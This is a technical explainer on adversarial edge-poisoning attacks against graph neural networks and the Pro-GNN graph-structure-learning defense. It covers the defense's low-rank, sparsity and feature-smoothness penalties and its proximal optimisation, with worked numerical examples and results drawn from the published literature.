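# Graph structure learning defenses against poisoned graphs: Pro-GNN and its successors

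## Poisoned graphs and how they mislead graph neural networks

Graph structure learning defenses train a graph neural network (GNN) on a graph whose edges an attacker may have altered. A GNN classifies each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours, so a false edge can mislead the classification. Jin, Ma and colleagues introduced Pro-GNN, a widely cited defense of this kind, in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020). It treats the edges as unknowns and learns a cleaned graph together with the classifier, assuming that real graphs are low-rank and sparse and link similar nodes. On graphs that standard attacks had corrupted in advance, Pro-GNN kept far more accuracy than an undefended network. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested Pro-GNN and six other defenses against attacks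 designed for each one. Measured robustness fell by about 40% on average, and almost half of the defenses did worse than no defense.

### Classifying nodes from a few labels

The task throughout is node classification. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper's label is its subject area, and the model has to predict most of the labels from a small number of labelled papers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used three such graphs. One of them, Cora, has 2,708 papers in seven classes, 5,429 citation links, and a vector of 1,433 word features for each paper. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class, which is 140 papers in Cora, or about 5% of the graph. The larger Pubmed graph had 60 training labels for 19,717 papers under the same rule.

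With so few labels, the edges carry a good deal of the information. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, and this tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class goes by the name of homophily. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) exploits it by averaging features over neighbours, twice:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

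For a graph with $N$ nodes, $A$ is the $N$-by-$N$ adjacency matrix, with a 1 at position $(i,j)$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and a 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, which keeps its own features in the calculation. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link, and the two factors $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ scale down the contribution of nodes with many links. $X$ has one row of features per node, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities, so $Z_{ic}$ is the probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$.

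Training compares $Z$ with the known labels only, but the features and edges of all nodes are used to calculate $Z$. Because the network averages over neighbours twice, its prediction for a node depends on everything within two links of that node. Using the graph can greatly improve accuracy. In one comparison, *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for a two-layer network without the graph.

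### One added edge

In a small example, a paper $v$ has two features, the weights of database and machine-learning vocabulary in its text, with values (0.6, 0.4). Its only link is to a paper $u$ with features (0.7, 0.3), and $u$ has no other links. The example simplifies a GCN to one round of averaging without weight matrices, and gives each paper the class of its larger averaged feature. A GCN weights node $j$ in node $i$'s average by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of links, including its self-link.

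Now an attacker adds an edge between $v$ and a machine-learning paper $w$, which has features (0.1, 0.9) and already had one link elsewhere.

| Paper | Features | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | (0.6, 0.4) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $u$ | (0.7, 0.3) | 1/2 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |
| $w$ | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Average for $v$** | | **(0.65, 0.35)** | **(0.52, 0.56)** |

The GCN now files $v$ under machine learning, though not a word of its text has changed. (The weights after the change do not sum to one. That is how the GCN's scaling works, and only the comparison between the two numbers matters here.)

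A paper with ten database neighbours would have kept its class. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of flips needed to misclassify a node usually grows in proportion to how many neighbours it has. With two rounds of averaging, the damage also spreads further, since $w$ reaches $u through $v$. An attacker can therefore change a node's prediction without altering that node's features or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019).

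### Poisoning, evasion and the budget

The example was an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the graph after training and the model stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, and the model learns its weights from the false edges. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is the more realistic setting for node classification. The unlabelled nodes are present during training, so anyone who tampers with them also tampers with the training data.

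Poisoning is a problem on two levels. Write $A_0$ for the clean graph and $A$ for the graph that the defender receives:

$$\max_{A\,\in\,\Phi(A_0)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A,X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A,X),\,y_L\big)$$

At the outer level, the attacker picks edges to maximize a loss that measures misclassification. At the inner level, the defender trains the model $f$ on the resulting graph using the known labels $y_L$, which gives weights $\theta^*$. The attacker has to anticipate this training because each candidate graph leads to a different trained model. An evasion attack has no inner level, because $\theta^*$ comes from the clean graph and stays fixed.

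The two kinds of damage can come apart. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, by changing 25% of its edges, and then swapped weights and graphs. Weights from the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and still 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph reached 40% on the poisoned graph and only 52% even on the clean one. That attack worked almost entirely by derailing the training. (It had optimized its edges for exactly that, so the 83% is no measure of what a dedicated evasion attack could do.)

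The set $\Phi(A_0)$ contains the graphs an attacker may produce under the perturbation budget $\Delta$, which are those satisfying $\|A-A_0\|_0\le 2\Delta$. The left side counts changed entries of the matrix, and the limit is $2\Delta$ because each undirected edge appears in the matrix twice. For attacks on the whole graph, researchers usually state the budget as a share of all edges. The version of Cora in the Pro-GNN experiments has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so a 5% budget allows about 253 flips (edges added or deleted). For attacks on one node, the budget is commonly a share of that node's degree, so a 70% budget allows seven flips for a node with ten neighbours.

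Some attacks have limits beyond the budget. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann allow only changes that leave the distribution of node degrees statistically almost the same, reasoning that a human inspector might otherwise notice the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues impose only the budget.

Even with a tight budget, an attacker faces too many combinations of edge flips to try them all, because those 2,485 nodes form about 3.1 million pairs and each pair is a possible flip. The attacker also cannot simply follow a gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image, because an edge is either present or absent.

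### How attackers choose their flips

Nettack (Zügner et al., 2018) attacks one chosen node. Because the attacker cannot see the defender's model, Nettack uses a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which simplifies to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. The attacker trains this surrogate once on the clean graph and freezes $W$. For every permitted edge flip, Nettack then computes by how much the highest-scoring wrong class would outscore the node's original class. It makes the flip with the largest margin, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the budget runs out. It needs no gradients to choose edges, because the surrogate is simple enough that Nettack can update each affected entry of $\hat A^2$ exactly in constant time. Nettack can also alter features, and it uses the surrogate's gradients to choose those changes. The defender trains the actual model only afterwards, on the altered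 graph.

Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph and addresses the two-level problem directly. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, trains a surrogate of the same simplified form for 100 steps of gradient descent, and differentiates the attacker's loss through all 100 steps with respect to each entry of the matrix. The resulting gradient estimates how a small change in each entry would affect the trained model. For existing edges, Metattack reverses the gradient's sign because those edges can only be deleted. It then flips the highest-scoring pair, restarts the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats. The attacker doesn't know the test nodes' true labels, so the strongest variant uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

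On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Metattack's changes added edges between nodes of different classes, and another 15.3% deleted edges within a class. Both kinds of change reduce homophily, but this pattern does not account for the attack's strength. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a baseline that used all the true labels to add cross-class edges and delete same-class edges at random. With 5% of the edges changed, the baseline raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. The damage depends heavily on which cross-class edges the attacker adds, and Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes the chosen ones so destructive.

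*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced projected gradient descent (PGD) on edges, which adjusts all potential flips together instead of choosing them one at a time. PGD gives every node pair a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of flipping that pair, and updates these numbers by gradient steps. After each step, it projects them back onto the budget by subtracting the same constant from all of them if their sum is too large and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. At the end, it randomly samples several sets of flips from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget. The gradients come from the GNN under attack, whose weights are known and fixed, so this is an evasion attack. Xu and colleagues also proposed a version for models that retrain, which alternates between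 updating the weights and updating the flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that this version is weaker than computing an evasion attack and training the defender on the resulting graph.

### Pro-GNN's threat model

Jin and colleagues designed Pro-GNN to defend against attacks that poison only the edges. The defender receives an adjacency matrix that an attacker has already altered, an unaltered feature matrix, and correct labels for some of the nodes. They have no clean copy of the graph and do not know which edges are false. PA-GNN, an earlier defense, learned to give less weight to adversarial edges by using additional clean graphs from a similar domain. Pro-GNN uses no such graphs, so it has to estimate the original graph from the poisoned edges, the features, the labels and prior assumptions about what real graphs look like.

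*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the model and all the data. Gray-box attackers know the data and the training labels but not the model's parameters. Black-box attackers have neither labels nor parameters and can only query the model. Nettack and Metattack are gray-box attacks, and the original tests of Pro-GNN used both.

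Researchers still use this setting. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses it to test 24 models that take their node features from language models, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack among its attacks. Ma and colleagues justify the setting with the example of citation networks, where links, texts and topics are public but the model is private.

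The assumption of clean features is harder to justify as realistic, since a person who can add a false citation to a paper can usually edit the paper as well. The assumption is still conventional. Of the seven defenses that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only one came with any discussion of altered features.

### Transfer attacks, adaptive attacks and the floor

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes flips against one model, such as a plain GCN, and then uses the poisoned graph against a different model. Off-the-shelf Nettack and Metattack are always transfer attacks when the target is Pro-GNN, because their surrogate is a simplified GCN that does not learn a graph. An adaptive attacker knows the full defense and optimizes against it, which for Pro-GNN means accounting for both the graph cleaning and the classifier.

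Good accuracy under a transfer attack, whose edges were chosen to hurt another model, is weaker evidence of robustness than good accuracy under an attack designed against the defense itself. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since the worst graph within the budget may be much more damaging than any found so far. For example, if a defense discards edges between dissimilar nodes, Metattack may use much of its budget on edges that will be discarded, because it doesn't account for the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would search only among edges that pass it. Transfer attacks are still useful, and Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, but a defender who relies on this depends on keeping that information secret.

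A defense against edge attacks should count as having failed if it is less accurate than a classifier that uses node features alone, since no edge attack can affect such a classifier. This baseline doesn't require a new model, because setting $A$ to zero makes $\hat A$ the identity matrix and turns the GCN into an ordinary feed-forward network. On the Citeseer citation graph, Zügner and Günnemann needed to change only 5% of the edges to push the GCN below a baseline of this kind. Comparing a defense only with an undefended GCN is therefore too lenient, because past that point the defense can beat the GCN by a wide margin and still be less accurate than a classifier that ignores the edges.

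Mujkanovic and colleagues measure their robustness score, RAUC, relative to this floor. They plot a model's accuracy under the strongest attack found at each budget and take the area between that curve and the accuracy of the structure-blind baseline, up to the budget where the two meet. They scale the score so that 0% matches the baseline and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout.

The accuracy floor set by a structure-blind network depends on the node features. Polblogs, a graph of political blogs that Jin and colleagues also used, has no node features, and the structure-blind network gets 51.8% on its two-class problem, barely above chance.

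## The three assumptions: low rank, sparsity and feature smoothness

Jin and colleagues turned each of Pro-GNN's three assumptions about real graphs into a penalty on the learned adjacency matrix $S$, a symmetric matrix of edge weights between 0 and 1 that takes the place of $A$. Leaving the classifier's own loss aside, Pro-GNN minimizes

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)$$

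The first term sums the squared differences between the entries of $S$ and $A$. It keeps the learned graph close to the received one, on the assumption that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed changes little. The other three terms penalize density, high rank and dissimilar neighbours, with strengths set by $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The first term is needed to balance these penalties. Jin and colleagues point out that an infinite $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ would make $S=0$ the best solution, since a graph without edges is perfectly sparse and has no dissimilar neighbours.

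### Low rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can produce all the others through weighted sums. In a graph of tight communities, members of the same community link to mostly the same nodes, so their rows in $A$ are similar and a few patterns account for most of the matrix. Jin and colleagues give the example of a social network where only a few factors influence who connects with whom. An edge between two communities disrupts this structure because the rows of the two nodes it joins then match neither community's pattern.

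The rank itself makes a poor penalty, since it changes only in whole steps and offers no gradient to follow. Pro-GNN penalizes the nuclear norm instead. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into patterns of rank one, $S=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the singular value $\sigma_i\ge 0$ measures how strongly pattern $i$ contributes. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

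$$\|S\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i$$

Pushing this sum down weakens every pattern and drives the faintest ones to zero, which lowers the rank as well.

The idea of cleaning an attacked graph through its singular values comes from Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*. They compared adjacency matrices before and after Nettack and found the differences mainly among the small singular values. Nettack flips a few edges around one node, and $n$ such flips form a star, whose largest singular value is only $\sqrt n$. Keeping only the largest singular values of the attacked graph may therefore remove the attack. Entezari and colleagues replaced both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix with rank-10 approximations and trained a GCN on the result. On Citeseer, Nettack cut the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 83% to 2%, and the preprocessing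 raised it back to 64%.

The $\sqrt n$ argument depends on flips that share a node, so it does not carry over to Metattack, which can place its flips anywhere. Entezari and colleagues also built an attack that alters the large singular values. Unlike their defense, Pro-GNN's penalty lowers all the singular values, including the largest. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage because Metattack enlarges singular values.

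Real graphs are not literally low-rank. Jin and colleagues' survey of attacks and defenses lists a rank of 2,192 for the clean Cora graph, which has 2,485 nodes, so its rank is about 88% of the maximum. Citeseer has rank 1,778 with 2,110 nodes, and Polblogs has rank 1,060 with 1,222. The assumption therefore has to mean that a few strong patterns carry most of the useful information and many weak ones carry the rest. Entezari and colleagues offer some support for this. When they kept only ten patterns from the clean Citeseer graph, a GCN still classified 80% of their target nodes correctly, down from 83%. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell further, from 82% to 76%.

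### A six-node illustration

A small invented graph can show how one false edge affects the rank and the nuclear norm. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and every node also has a link to itself. Before the false edge is added, the adjacency matrix has only two distinct rows, (1,1,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,1,1), so its rank is 2. Its nonzero singular values are 3 and 3, so its nuclear norm is 6.

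Now suppose an attacker links node 3 to node 4. Row 3 becomes (1,1,1,1,0,0), row 4 becomes (0,0,1,1,1,1), and the rank rises to 4. The singular values are about 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59, which sum to 7.46. Most of the increase comes from the two small new values. A defense that shrinks singular values would reduce those two to zero first.

The self-loops make the method look better than it is, however. Pro-GNN shrinks the matrix before the GCN adds self-loops, which it does by adding the identity matrix when it averages over neighbours. Without self-loops, node 1 links to nodes 2 and 3 while node 2 links to nodes 1 and 3, so even two members of the same triangle have different rows.

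| Six-node graph | Rank, with self-loops | Nuclear norm, with self-loops | Rank, without | Nuclear norm, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| One edge between them | 4 | 7.46 | 6 | 8.29 |

Without self-loops, the rank is already at its maximum before the attack, so the false edge cannot raise it. The nuclear norm still rises, but by less than 4%, compared with 24% with self-loops. The penalty can even favour deleting a genuine edge over the false one. In the attacked graph without self-loops, removing the false edge lowers the nuclear norm by 0.29, while removing the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers it by 1.10. Six nodes are too few to predict what happens on Cora, but the example shows that the nuclear norm does not always penalize a false edge between communities the most.

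### Sparsity

Most people in a social network know only a tiny fraction of the others, and most papers cite only a few of the papers they could cite. Cora has an edge for only 0.16% of its node pairs, which comes to about four neighbours per node. Pro-GNN expresses this as a penalty on the sum of the absolute entries of $S$:

$$\|S\|_1=\sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}|$$

For an ordinary unweighted graph, the sum of the absolute values of the adjacency matrix's entries is twice the number of edges. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but a count, like the rank, has no useful gradient. Penalizing the sum shrinks large and small weights at the same rate, so it can reduce small ones to zero.

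The sparsity penalty puts the same pressure on every edge, so it does not distinguish false edges from genuine ones. An attack also does not make the graph noticeably dense. According to the survey by Jin and colleagues, Cora has 5,763 edges after Metattack makes changes equal to 25% of the original edge count, which is still fewer than five neighbours per node on average.

The sparsity penalty is more useful when combined with the low-rank penalty. A low-rank approximation of a sparse matrix usually has small nonzero entries throughout, including between nodes that were never linked, and the sparsity penalty removes them. Richard, Savalle and Vayatis (2012) proposed adding the two penalties together for this reason in *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices*. They had in mind matrices made of separate blocks, such as the adjacency matrix of a network of communities. In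 one example, they took a noisy graph with irrelevant and missing edges and minimized the squared difference from the observed matrix plus the two penalties, which are the first three terms of Pro-GNN's objective.

They tested the combination on a university's Facebook network of 41,554 users, keeping only the 10% with the most friends and flipping edges at random. The task was to find the false friendships and recover the hidden ones, measured by a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 5% of the edges flipped, both penalties together scored 0.9293 and the nuclear norm alone scored 0.9291. With 20% flipped, the scores were 0.8997 and 0.8853. The second penalty therefore added little on this graph, though it helped more when there was more noise.

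Richard and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the recovered matrix can be from the true one. The bound assumes that the errors in the matrix are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. An attacker's edge flips meet none of these conditions. Each flip depends on the ones before it, and most add edges, so the errors do not average zero. The bound also concerns the total squared error, whereas an attacker aims for the few errors that change classifications.

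### Feature smoothness

Papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary, and friends tend to share attributes. To measure how far a graph departs from this, one can multiply each edge's weight by the squared difference between the features of its two ends and add up the results. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of node degrees in the learned graph, $d_i=\sum_j S_{ij}$, and let $L=D-S$, a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. Then

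$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, and the factor of one half corrects for counting each edge twice. The two sides agree because each squared difference expands into $\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2x_i^\top x_j$. Summed over all pairs, the squared lengths give $\sum_i d_i\|x_i\|^2$, which is the part that comes from $D$, and the products give the part that comes from $S$.

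In the earlier example of the database paper $v$, the genuine edge to $u$ adds 0.02 to the penalty and the false edge to $w$ adds 0.50, 25 times as much. A defense that has to reduce some edge weight would start with the edge to $w$.

In this form, a node with a hundred links enters the sum a hundred times and a node with one link enters it once, so the best-connected nodes dominate. Pro-GNN removes this dependence on degree by using the normalized Laplacian $\hat L=D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$:

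$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

Because of normalization, each linked node contributes its squared length $\|x_i\|^2$ exactly once when this sum is expanded, however many links it has. The features are fixed, so as long as no node loses all its links, the learned graph can change only $\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,x_i^\top x_j/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, a weighted total of the similarity between neighbours. Minimizing the penalty means making this total large.

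As a side effect, normalization gives two nodes with identical features a nonzero difference if their degrees differ. In the example, $v$ and $w$ have two links each after the attack and $u$ has one, so the genuine edge now adds about 0.08 to the smoothness penalty. The false edge adds 0.25, only about three times as much.

The use of feature similarity against attacks goes back to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, who noticed that attacks tend to link a target to nodes with different features. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which for two papers is the number of words that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. In one case Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours. It deleted an edge to a node with an index of 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target. (An index of 0.113 is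 not high, so genuine neighbours can look fairly unlike each other too.)

Wu and colleagues also tested an early form of edge learning on a single node. After Nettack, a GCN misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. When they made the edge weights trainable, the GCN classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges between nodes with no features in common had received low weights, so they concluded that a defender could skip the learning and delete such edges before training. On 40 target nodes in Cora-ML, the deletion raised accuracy under Nettack from 2.5% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. Pro-GNN keeps the trainable weights but replaces the deletion with a penalty on edges between dissimilar nodes, so such an edge can remain if the other terms in the objective outweigh the penalty.

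Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, prove that attacks raise the average feature difference between neighbours. They call this difference "smoothness", so in their terms an attack increases smoothness. For example, if a node has five links, counting its self-loop, and four lead to nodes of its own class, then one in five links has a feature difference when features depend only on class. Adding a false edge to another class raises this share to two in six, and deleting a same-class edge raises it to one in four. The proof is sound, but it assumes that features reflect each node's class, apart from noise that is the same for every node. This excludes the case most useful to an attacker, in which a node from another class has features similar to the target's.

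### Measurements under Metattack

Jin and colleagues support their assumptions with four measurements of a graph under Metattack. The attack enlarged the singular values of the adjacency matrix, and the matrix's rank rose quickly as the share of changed edges grew. Removing adversarial edges from the poisoned graph lowered the rank faster than removing normal edges. Feature differences also tended to be larger across adversarial edges than across normal ones.

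These four results fit the low-rank and smoothness penalties, but none of them measures sparsity. All four also describe only Metattack, which the attacker computes without regard to any defense, so they do not show whether an edge has to look unusual to do damage. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard, a defense that weights edges by feature similarity, the attacks linked nodes with very similar features.

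The survey by Jin and colleagues reports results for Metattack and other attacks that ignore defenses. These include an attack by Xu and colleagues that alternates between updating weights and flips, and DICE, which randomly links nodes of different classes and deletes links within a class. The table gives the survey's results for Cora, with a budget of 25% of the edges for each attack.

| Cora graph | Edges | Rank | Accuracy of an undefended GCN |
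|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5,069 | 2,192 | 83.1% |
| DICE | 5,053 | 2,271 | 75.2% |
| Metattack | 5,763 | 2,321 | 38.4% |
| Alternating attack | 6,338 | 2,456 | 62.5% |

All three attacks raise the rank, which supports the low-rank assumption, but the size of the increase predicts the damage poorly. The alternating attack adds 264 to the rank, twice as much as Metattack, yet leaves the GCN far more accurate. On Citeseer, raising the Metattack budget from 20% to 25% lowered the rank slightly, from 1,902 to 1,888, while the GCN lost another six percentage points of accuracy. DICE leaves slightly fewer edges than the clean graph has, so a defender who looked only at sparsity would not notice the attack.

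Jin and colleagues also ran Pro-GNN on Cora and Citeseer with only one component switched on at a time, which gives some idea of how much each assumption contributes. The nuclear norm was the most effective component on its own, and feature smoothness also did much better than an undefended GCN. Sparsity alone made little difference unless the graph was heavily poisoned. This ordering fits the formulas, since only the sparsity penalty does not depend on which nodes an edge connects.

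### Where feature smoothness does not apply

Polblogs has no node features, so Jin and colleagues use the identity matrix as $X$, which gives every blog a single feature of its own. The squared difference $\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ is then 2 for every pair of blogs, and the unnormalized penalty reduces to the sum of all edge weights, which is the same as the sparsity penalty. The normalized penalty equals the number of nodes that have at least one link, whichever nodes they link to, so it provides no information about which edges to remove. Jin and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to zero on Polblogs and rely on the other terms. Wu and colleagues left Polblogs out of their defense tests because their filter needs features.

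Other graphs have node features, but the smoothness assumption is false for them. In a marketplace where buyers trade with sellers, links normally join unlike nodes, so a penalty on feature differences would weaken the genuine edges first. Researchers call such graphs heterophilic. *GARNET* (2022), which introduces another defense based on low-rank structure, notes that Pro-GNN relies on adjacent nodes having similar attributes. Its experiments on heterophilic graphs used GPRGNN, a network that can adapt to links between unlike nodes. Every earlier defense in the comparison made GPRGNN much less accurate than it was with no defense.

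A graph can have low rank even when its linked nodes are dissimilar. If every buyer on the marketplace trades with every seller, all buyers share one row of $A$ and all sellers share another, so the rank is only 2. Removing the weaker patterns can still reduce accuracy on heterophilic graphs. *GARNET* attributes part of the loss to the negative edge weights produced by truncated singular value decomposition, the technique Entezari and colleagues used, because these weights interfere with GPRGNN's ability to adapt. Pro-GNN avoids negative weights by keeping every weight between 0 and 1.

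## How Pro-GNN learns the graph and the classifier together

The closeness term and the three penalties can clean a graph without using any labels. Pro-GNN adds the classifier's training loss as a fifth term, and minimizes the sum over both the learned matrix $S$ and the classifier's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\ \|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y_L\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)$$

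$$\text{subject to}\quad S=S^\top,\quad 0\le S_{ij}\le 1$$

The classifier $f_\theta$ is the two-layer GCN with $S$ in place of $A$. The symmetry condition keeps the graph undirected. An attacker has to add or delete whole edges, but the defender can adjust edge weights continuously, for example from 1 to 0.97, which makes it possible to learn $S$ by gradient descent.

### What the four weights trade off

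Each of the four weights controls how far Pro-GNN may depart from the received graph $A$ to meet one of its other objectives. If all four are zero, the best $S$ is $A$, and Pro-GNN becomes an ordinary GCN. Jin and colleagues varied the weights on a copy of Cora in which Metattack had changed 10% of the edges.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Range tried on Cora | Result of an extremely large value |
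|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Sum of edge weights | 0.00025 to 0.064 | $S=0$ |
| $\beta$ | Nuclear norm | 0 to 5 | $S=0$ |
| $\gamma$ | Classification loss | 0.0625 to 16 | $S$ fits the training labels and little else |
| $\lambda$ | Feature differences across edges | 1.25 to 320 | $S=0$ |

If each penalty competes with the closeness term alone, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\alpha/2$ from the weight of every existing edge, and the nuclear norm subtracts $\beta/2$ from every singular value. At the top of the range, $\beta=5$ would therefore erase every pattern in the graph with a singular value below 2.5. A well-chosen $\beta$ raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with $\beta=0$, but values that were too large or too small hurt it. Large values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ also hurt accuracy badly, while accuracy was less sensitive to $\gamma$.

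The values of different weights are not comparable. For instance, doubling every feature value quadruples the smoothness penalty, so a sensible $\lambda$ depends on how the features are scaled.

The defender has to choose these weights without knowing how many edges are false. Jin and colleagues tuned them using the loss and accuracy on validation nodes, which belong to the same poisoned graph. According to GitPedia's *Pro GNN*, a copy of the instructions published with the code, each dataset uses the same settings at every attack strength. This is fair in one respect, because a defender could not tune the settings to an attack of unknown size.

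### One pass through the algorithm

Changing $S$ and $\theta$ together is difficult, so Pro-GNN alternates between them. Jin and colleagues' Algorithm 1 runs as follows, with learning rates $\eta$ for the graph and $\eta'$ for the classifier:

1. Set $S=A$ and give $\theta$ random values.
2. Take one gradient step on $S$, using the three terms that have gradients: $S\leftarrow S-\eta\nabla_S\big(\|S-A\|_F^2+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)\big)$.
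3. Reduce every singular value of $S$ by $\eta\beta$, stopping at zero.
4. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, again stopping at zero.
5. Replace $S$ by $(S+S^\top)/2$, then raise negative entries to 0 and lower entries above 1 to 1.
6. Hold $S$ fixed and take $\tau$ gradient steps on the classifier's weights, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta'\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}$.
7. Go back to step 2 until a stopping condition holds.

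The classifier keeps its weights between passes, so it adjusts to a gradually changing graph instead of starting again each time. The closeness term does not affect the first gradient step, because $S$ still equals $A$ and its gradient, $2(S-A)$, is zero. The classifier is still random at that point, so the labels contribute little more than noise until it has had some training.

### The two shrinking steps

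Steps 3 and 4 are needed because neither the nuclear norm nor the sum of absolute entries has a gradient everywhere. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which is where a sparsity penalty should push small weights. If an entry is 0.06 and the penalty moves it by 0.1 per step, an ordinary gradient step would overshoot to −0.04 and the next would return it to 0.06, so it would never settle at zero.

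A proximal step avoids this problem by solving a small minimization exactly. Given a current matrix $Z$ and a penalty $R$, it finds the matrix that best balances a low penalty against staying near $Z$:

$$\mathrm{prox}_R(Z)=\arg\min_S\ \tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2+R(S)$$

For the sparsity penalty with threshold $t$, the solution treats each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_1}(Z)_{ij}=\mathrm{sgn}(Z_{ij})\,\max(|Z_{ij}|-t,\,0)$$

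With $t=0.1$, an entry of 0.69 becomes 0.59 and an entry of 0.06 becomes 0 and stays there.

The nuclear norm step does the same to the singular values. If $Z=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i)\,V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then

$$\mathrm{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_*}(Z)=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\max(\sigma_i-t,\,0)\big)\,V^\top$$

The documentation for PyProximal, a Python library of proximal operators, also defines this step as the sparsity step applied to the singular values. Pro-GNN uses the thresholds $t=\eta\beta$ for singular values and $t=\eta\alpha$ for entries.

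The two triangles joined by a false edge between nodes 3 and 4 can serve as a numerical example. Without self-loops, which is how Pro-GNN receives a graph, the singular values are 2.41, 1.73, 1.73, 1, 1 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.5, chosen for illustration, reduces them to 1.91, 1.23, 1.23, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying the three matrices back together gives new edge weights:

| Pair of nodes | Before | After, without self-loops | After, with self-loops |
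|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (genuine edge) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 (genuine edge) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 3 and 4 (false edge) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

With self-loops, the step weakens the false edge the most, as the low-rank assumption would predict, but without them it weakens that edge the least. The step weakens faint patterns, and whether a false edge belongs to one depends on the rest of the graph.

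The step without self-loops also creates small weights where no edge existed. Nodes 1 and 5, in different triangles, have a link of weight 0.06, and nodes 1 and 4 have one of −0.02. An entry threshold of 0.1 removes both and lowers the three weights in the table to 0.57, 0.59 and 0.73. Step 5 then changes nothing in this example, because every entry is already between 0 and 1 and the matrix is symmetric.

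### What happens to a single edge

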